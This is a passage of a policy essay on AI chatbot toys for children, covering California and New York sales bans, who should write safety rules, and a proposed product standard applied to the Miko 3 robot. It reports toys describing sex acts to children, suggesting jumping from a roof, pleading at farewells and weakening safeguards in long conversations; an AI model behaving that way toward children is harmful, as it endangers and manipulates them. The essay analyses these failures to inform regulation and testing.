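Existing toy inspections also don't cover what a toy says. In Public Citizen's *AI is not a Toy*, Lennon Torres of the campaign group Heat Initiative points out that toy rules cover choking hazards, lead paint and sharp edges but not a stuffed animal that describes sex acts to a six-year-old. Since July 2026, US importers have had to file safety certificate data electronically before goods enter the country, but Feldman told toymakers that this creates no new testing requirements. A talking toy could therefore arrive with complete paperwork for its seams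 and battery without anyone at the border checking what it says.

### The arguments over sales bans

The Toy Association, which represents US toymakers, opposes moratoria and supports studying the toys instead. It is also writing its own safety guidelines, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026). State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote California's ban, said in a statement quoted by Giella that the ban "lets us hit the pause button" while lawmakers get the protections right. Both sides say they want time to develop standards, but they disagree about whether children should use the toys in the meantime.

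Neither ban requires anyone to study the toys or write a standard. The Toy Association described a study committee in an earlier New York bill, but the amended text omits it. The bans could also make research harder. Both laws exempt some systems that a business uses only internally, which might cover a prototype in a company's laboratory. It is less clear whether a university could build talking toys and lend them to families for a study.

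Business groups also objected that California's bill was too vague. The Civil Justice Association of California warned that its definition of a toy could cover products that nobody thinks of as toys, and that unclear rules would invite lawsuits. Legislators then lowered the age limit from under 18 to under 16 and specified physical products. They also added marketing to the definition, which makes it harder to avoid by relabeling a product. The California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they knowingly sold a banned toy, but the final text has no such condition. Small shops may find this harsh, because they can't tell from the box whether a toy remembers its user. But the condition might have given marketplaces a reason not to ask whether the toys they sell are banned.

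A ban also treats careful and careless companies alike. FoloToy greatly improved its bear within a year, but if the bear counts as a companion chatbot, the company can't sell either version in California from January. At the federal level, Feldman wants to avoid rules that unnecessarily impede technological progress. Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored California's bill, replies that a temporary ban does not discourage innovation. But a company that can't sell in two of the largest states has less reason to invest. The lost investment may be worth accepting for products aimed at three-year-olds, since most parents polled did not want AI companions for their children.

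In October 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. According to DLA Piper (2025), he was concerned that such broad restrictions might amount to a ban on children's use of conversational bots. Less than a year later he signed an outright ban on chatbot toys. The two decisions are compatible if he thinks teenagers have more to gain from chatbots than toddlers do from talking toys. But the toy ban does not let a company stay on the market by making its product safe enough, as AB 1064 would have.

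Free speech may be the strongest legal objection to bans on AI toys in the United States. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state could not show that the games directly harmed minors. A toymaker could argue that the evidence against AI toys is similarly indirect, since it comes mostly from conversations adults had while testing the toys. The toy bans are also broader in one respect, because the California law let parents buy the games for their children.

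The states can reasonably answer that they ban a kind of product, whatever opinions it expresses, and that courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. At an early stage of Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, the judge declined to accept that it is. Padilla likewise presents his law as ordinary consumer safety, applied to the technology inside a toy. New York's definition is more open to challenge because it depends partly on whether the toy asks emotional questions. As of late November, The Dispute Index listed it as unknown whether any company would sue. Miko told Giella that it supports clear standards and is working to comply with state laws.

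Some supporters of the bans want AI toys prohibited permanently. Public Citizen's model bill would prohibit all of them, and the group's Ilana Beller compares giving a child one to leaving a young child alone in a room with an adult stranger. New York's sponsor, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, said there was "no way in hell" that a teddy bear or Barbie should have a chatbot in it, according to Route Fifty's *New York lawmaker wants moratorium on sale of AI chatbot-enabled kids’ toys* (2026). Better filters would not resolve an objection to having chatbots in toys at all. But the laws they supported are temporary, and California's expires on January 1, 2031, even if no one has written a standard by then.

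## Who should set the rules, and what a standard would require

Toymakers, labs, retailers, governments and independent auditors all have some claim to write the rules for the toys that could return to sale when the California and New York bans end.

### Leaving the rules to deployers

A toymaker knows things about its toy rabbit that an AI lab can't, such as that the child is four, sleeps with the rabbit, and will tell it about her dead hamster. Families also disagree about whether a toy should mention heaven, so several toys with different answers can serve them better than one rule for everybody.

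Toymakers can also point to their own safety work. In CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026), a toymaker describes limiting what the toy talks about, filtering replies at several points and monitoring real use. Bondu said thousands of families tried its toy over 18 months without reporting any unsafe or inappropriate behavior. An outside body would struggle to arrange a trial that large.

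But a lack of complaints is weak evidence when parents don't hear most of the conversations. Variety is also useful only if buyers can see it, and parents can't choose a toy for how it talks about death if no toymaker publishes that. In January 2026, more than 100 organizations, experts and relatives wrote to toymakers asking them to publish their answers to a Senate inquiry, according to Fairplay's *100+ Experts and Organizations Urge Transparency from AI Toy Companies* (2026). They complained that buyers get "limited information" about how the toys work.

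Toymakers could meet that objection by publishing their rules. They would then have a good case for deciding what their toys say about heaven, but not for deciding whether the toys explain how to light a match, because no family benefits from having a choice between toys that do and toys that don't. Their case is weakest for deciding how a toy responds when a child says goodbye, since the toymaker may earn more when the child stays.

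### Leaving the rules to labs

Most of the AI toys whose suppliers are known run on models from a handful of labs. PIRG's R.J. Cross told Landymore that labs with no child-safe version of their own chatbots let anyone with a credit card build a children's product on the same technology. She said they are "leaving child safety up to unvetted third parties and walking away". University of Cambridge researchers who studied young children playing with AI toys want labs to do more than ask a question at sign-up. According to MLex's *AI toys need regulation, new safety kitemarks, systemic impact study urges* (2026), they want labs to supply models for toys only to developers who follow the researchers' recommendations.

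An idea from legal theory supports part of this. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Suppose a sexual-content filter for conversations with small children costs $300,000 to build and test. If 100 toymakers each build one, they spend $30 million in total, and the three-person companies probably build theirs badly. A lab could build it once and supply it to all of them.

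By the same reasoning, the toymaker rather than the lab should keep a toy from sounding heartbroken when someone says goodbye. If a lab trained its model never to sound hurt when someone leaves, the model would write worse dialogue for novelists. The toymaker can prevent the problem with a sentence in the system prompt and an afternoon of testing.

A strict lab may also drive careless customers to an open-weight model or, as FoloToy apparently did, to another company's platform. Supporters of vetting can answer that it doesn't have to stop everyone. Well-known brands want good models from a reputable supplier, and retailers could refuse toys whose makers won't say where their model came from.

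Another problem with letting labs set all the rules is that a few companies, most of them American, would decide what toys around the world tell children about God. They already do this to some extent through their models' defaults, but deployers can currently change those. The case for leaving the rules to labs is therefore strong for a short list of prohibitions and much weaker for the rest of a toy's behavior.

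### Leaving the rules to retailers and app stores

Amazon announced its approval rule for AI toys nine days after campaigners wrote to it. J. Paul Wright of Alliance 4 Children told Giella that the company had acted "where most governments have not". A retailer can also influence sellers abroad whom a state attorney general would struggle to reach, because those sellers want their products listed.

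This power has a precedent in social media. In *The New Governors* (2018), the legal scholar Kate Klonick described how Facebook, Twitter and YouTube came to write and enforce detailed rules on users' speech, with little direct accountability to those users. Amazon's rule similarly affects parents and toymakers who had no say in it and can't read the full criteria. Amazon also sells children's versions of its Alexa speakers, so it is judging products that may compete with them.

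Retailers can reply that shops have always chosen what to stock and that a rejected toymaker can sell elsewhere. This argument is good when a high-street toy shop makes it, but less convincing from a company so large that many small toymakers depend on it.

Retailers seem better suited to enforcing a standard than to writing one. A Walmart buyer has no particular expertise in how a toy should respond to a frightened child, but can easily check whether the toy has a valid certificate. A retailer could also check the certificate again after an update, which would help because one-time approval doesn't cover later changes to the toy.

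### Leaving the rules to legislatures and standards bodies

An advocate quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) argued for public rules because "we cannot rely on corporations" to decide whether toys are safe. Voters can remove legislators, and a law applies to careless sellers as well as to companies with a famous brand to protect.

Parents seem to want some public benchmark. The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, commissioned a survey of 1,000 UK parents for *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026). In the survey, 91% said a recognized safety mark for AI toys would be important, and 29% called it essential. BSI sells certification, so it has an interest in this result, and parents gave up nothing by saying yes. The figures still suggest that few parents think they can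 judge these toys unaided.

Legislation is slow, though, and legislators can target the wrong behavior, as New York arguably did when it defined the banned toys by whether they encourage attachment, not whether they give dangerous advice. A common solution is to have the legislature set the aims and a standards body work out the details. Feldman of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission told toymakers that the Consumer Product Safety Act already favors consensus standards, which industry, consumer groups and technical experts write together.

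A standards committee has a weaker mandate than a legislature. Companies can pay staff to attend its meetings for years, while consumer groups often can't. This may not matter much for a limit on magnet strength, but it matters more for a rule on whether a toy may tell a child that it is her friend. The Cambridge researchers want regulation to limit such statements, yet many parents whose children use an AI toy daily are open to companionship from it. Technical expertise can't settle that disagreement, so elected legislators should either decide it themselves or require toymakers to offer a setting that lets parents choose.

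### Leaving the checks to independent auditors

Toymakers, labs and retailers all say they take child safety seriously, but outsiders can rarely check whether they do. Lin and colleagues propose confidential audits before release. Products that pass would receive a certificate, those that fail would receive a report on what to fix, and anyone could look up a product's status.

The obvious difficulty is that companies pay their own auditors. kidSAFE, the certification program that Miko uses, says a company signs up and pays for membership before the audit. This is normal, but an auditor who fails too many customers may lose them to a more lenient one. Even laboratories that test for physical hazards sometimes cheat, and Feldman said his agency was revoking the accreditation of Chinese labs that had issued falsified reports.

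An experiment in India suggests a remedy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat that had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. Those auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. A toy standard could use the same arrangement, although a judgment that a toy handled a child's sadness badly is harder to recheck than a pollution reading from a chimney.

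Auditors also need someone else to define what counts as a failure. Lin and colleagues classed as problematic a commercial prompt that barred the AI from discussing "sensitive, personal, or emotional topics" and from offering guidance if the user persisted. A cautious toymaker might write the same instructions and consider them a safety rule. Whether that rule protects a child depends on what people want the toy to do when she says she is frightened, and an auditor has no special authority to decide that.

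### Dividing responsibility along the supply chain

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. The same problem arises when several companies contribute to an AI product. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Cobbe, Veale and Singh describe an "accountability horizon", beyond which a company can't see who else is involved in a system or what they are doing. For example, OpenAI may not know that a customer makes toy bears, and a shop that sells the bears may not know that OpenAI is involved.

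Calabresi's test helps to divide the work, because it gives different answers for different failures.

| Failure | Who can probably prevent it most cheaply | How |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit sexual content in a children's product | The lab | Ask who the users are and supply one filter to every toymaker |
| A toy that pleads with a child at bedtime | The deployer | Write a rule against it and test farewells |
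| An uncertified toy from a seller abroad | The retailer | Refuse the listing |
| A family that keeps using a toy with a known fault | The deployer, with the retailer's help | Update the toy and write to its buyers |
| An auditor who passes everything | The regulator | Recheck a sample and withdraw accreditation |

The test is less useful when both companies have to act. A lab may know that its model's safeguards weaken in long conversations, while only the toymaker can limit how long a child talks. If the law puts the whole cost on one company, the other has less reason to do its part, whether that means the lab warning the toymaker or the toymaker setting a limit.

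Calabresi and Hirschoff refined the test in 1972 by asking which party can best compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and act on the result. A small toymaker that has never seen the lab's test results isn't in that position. A lab should therefore have to tell its customers about known weaknesses that matter to children.

A family also needs one company to complain to. The best candidate is the company whose name is on the box, because it chose the model, wrote or bought the prompt, and advertised the product. It could then recover money from a supplier at fault. A three-person company would struggle to negotiate contract terms that allow this with OpenAI or Google, which is a reason for the law to set some of those terms.

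### Why testing the model cannot certify the product

An alignment standard is a shared, checkable requirement for how an AI system should behave and whose interests it should serve. Applying one only to models would be convenient because there are far fewer models than products, and labs already have staff who test the models.

However, a deployer changes the behavior that the test measured. In *MinorBench* (2025), Khoo, Chua and Shong gave six models questions that a child might ask about subjects such as self-harm, drugs and sex. They repeated the questions with several system prompts, and refusal rates varied considerably with the prompt. A certificate for a model therefore doesn't cover the products built with it. A toymaker that chooses from three models, three speech recognizers and three filters, with memory on or off, has 54 possible products before it writes the system prompt.

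A product can also fail by giving a reply that would pass any test for harmful content. CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026) describes the Cambridge researchers' year-long study of children under five. When one child told a toy "I love you", it answered with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". The reply contains no sex, violence or dangerous advice, and on a screen it would just look like a clumsy error message, but here it met a child's affection with a warning.

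Model tests can still save toymakers work. If a lab has shown that its model reliably refuses to describe sex acts to children under a range of prompts, the toymaker can concentrate on testing how its toy handles farewells and secrets. It still has to test the finished toy, just as it has to check that a battery its supplier has already tested doesn't overheat inside the toy.

### What a product standard would have to contain

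The company should first write down how the product is meant to behave. For a toy, this would include what it does when a child mentions death, asks for a secret, wants to stop, or says someone has hurt her. The document should also rank the competing interests, because the company wants sales, the parent wants control, and the child wants a friend who stays. A reasonable ranking would put the child's safety first, the parent's choices second, and the company's sales last. On topics like heaven, the standard could require the company to choose an answer and publish it, without dictating which one.

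Testers should then use the toy as sold, through its microphone, including with recordings of young children's voices. They should count conversations as well as replies, because failures may cluster late in long ones. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of hour-long conversations contain a serious failure, testers need about 300 in a row without one:

0.99^300 ≈ 5%

Ten toys running for 30 hours each could produce that many, with software playing the child's part. Adults would still have to review the replies and observe a smaller number of real children, since software can't show whether a toddler is upset.

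The maker should disclose which model and version the toy uses, and any company between the maker and the lab that built the model, so that a regulator could find every affected toy if the lab later discovered a fault. The maker could share the system prompt with the auditor alone.

A certificate should also expire when the product's prompt or model changes, and the product should then be tested again. "The bear you buy in November may change by February," according to the summary of Pendley (2026), in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*. Neumann and colleagues report that, within months, Anthropic changed its instructions to Claude from permitting some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic content. The standard should also require a record of who approved each change, since xAI has blamed unauthorized edits for some of Grok's offensive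 replies.

Neumann and colleagues also describe proposals for models that write their own instructions as they learn from experience. A company that tests a toy only when an employee edits the prompt would miss changes the model makes to its own instructions. Toys that use such models would also need tests at fixed intervals.

Companies should have to report serious incidents to a body that can warn other makers, even when a parent caught the problem in time. But many parents want a toy that saves nothing, which would leave no record to investigate. As a compromise, a company could, with the parent's prior consent, keep only the few minutes around a reply that a filter or the parent has flagged, and delete them after the investigation.

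Deployers should not be able to remove some protections. A toy should stop when a child asks it to, should not claim to be alive when she sincerely wants to know, and should not promise to keep a secret from every adult. A rule to always tell the parents would endanger a child whose parent is hurting her, so the toy should encourage her to tell an adult she trusts. Labs could train such rules into a model so that deployers can't override them, as OpenAI already does with other rules, and testers would then check that the finished toy still follows them.

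### Which existing standards come close

In May 2026, BSI found no widely recognized framework that specifically covers how AI toys behave and affect children's development. Parents can look for a CE or UKCA mark, but BSI explains that those marks concern risks such as choking. The Toy Association says US toys must meet more than 100 safety standards and tests, all of which it describes as ensuring physical safety.

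One of those is F963, the toy safety standard written by ASTM International, a US-based standards organization. According to ASTM International, its latest revision changed requirements for battery access, materials that expand, projectiles and noise. ASTM's F3463, a guide for connected products that now covers AI, is closer to what AI toys need. *ASTM Revises Connected Consumer Products Standard* describes duties to assess safety before sale, test software and collect data on incidents. But the guide is a general one, for products ranging from smart home devices to autonomous robots, and the hazards ASTM mentions are accidents, injuries and poor security. It could supply the procedure for a toy standard, but someone else would have to add the questions about secrets and farewells.

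kidSAFE offers several seals. Its SAFE CERTIFIED seal is open to AI toys and chatbots, as kidSAFE explains, and companies can build on it to earn the kidSAFE+ COPPA seal. That seal requires age screening, parental consent, data security and a compliant privacy policy, with a new audit every year. The US Federal Trade Commission has approved it as a privacy program, according to kidSAFE's *About our seals*. Another seal is for AI developers, whose obligations include attending seminars and having a procedure for complaints about AI safety (kidSAFE lists webinars and conference sessions among the options). Seminars may well help a small toymaker, but attendance doesn't show what its bear says.

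Industry groups are also writing guidance. The Toy Association's *AI in Toys* (2026) reports that the group was working on "rigorous, voluntary" guidelines in March 2026. The Children's Advertising Review Unit, part of the US self-regulation body BBB National Programs, has published a risk matrix that links possible harms to steps companies can take. The working group behind it represented toy, gaming, food, streaming and advertising technology brands, according to BBB National Programs' *Generative AI Risk Matrix*. The group has since added researchers and academics, which should make its advice more credible. But the guidance is voluntary, and the sellers that most need it will probably ignore it.

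International standards each cover part of the problem. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization manages AI, so a company could follow it carefully and still sell a toy that acts clingy. ETSI EN 303 645 covers the security of connected devices, and ISO/IEC 27566-1, which BSI urges governments to use, covers age checks. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards on topics such as risk management and human oversight for systems that count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. An AI toy counts as high-risk only if EU law requires an outside body to assess it, so these standards may not apply to most talking toys.

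Benchmarks such as MinorBench come closest to testing what an AI says to children, but they mostly use typed questions, so the results don't cover misheard speech or a filter that weakens after 40 minutes.

### Applying the requirements to Miko 3

Miko 3 is a useful example because it is one of the better toys. PIRG found it relatively careful in 2025 and improved in 2026, and its maker, Miko, is unusually willing to discuss safety. The table compares the six requirements with what the company and outside testers have made public.

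| Requirement | What is public about Miko 3 |
|---|---|
| Written norms | A promise of "No unsafe conversations" and a list of four safety layers, but no stated rules on death, secrets or goodbyes |
| Tests of the toy as sold | Short sets of tests by PIRG and Common Sense Media; Miko cites its own benchmarks, apparently without publishing the results |
| Disclosure of the model | Not named in its safety page or privacy policy |
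| Retesting after updates | Miko claims continuous safety testing, but publishes no results by version |
| Incident reports | No public record; in PIRG's 2025 test, parents got a summary of activities and no transcript |
| Protections that the company can't remove | None announced; parents can turn the chatbot off |

Miko 3 would fail most of this list on public evidence. That doesn't mean the robot is dangerous, because Miko may have unpublished rules and test results. An auditor with access to them could fill in several rows within days.

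In a statement to Giella, Miko said that it leads on safety and that its robot is "kidSAFE+ COPPA certified". The robot could meet every privacy requirement that kidSAFE lists and still suggest jumping from a roof, as it did to Common Sense Media's tester, but a parent could easily take the seal as evidence that its conversations are safe. A product test should include the tester's question in several phrasings, at each age setting, and again an hour into a conversation.

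The list would also include matters other than unsafe content, such as Miko 3's daily "gems". Oregon legislators passed a bill in March 2026 that bans rewards based on engagement, according to The Toy Association, though it isn't clear that the bill would cover a robot's stickers. Under a product standard, Miko would have to write down what the gems are for and test whether they make it harder for children to stop using the robot.

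Education Week reports that the toys Common Sense Media tested, including Miko 3, often gave wrong answers about history and science. Miko calls its product an educational robot, so testers should check the accuracy of its answers as well as its behavior.
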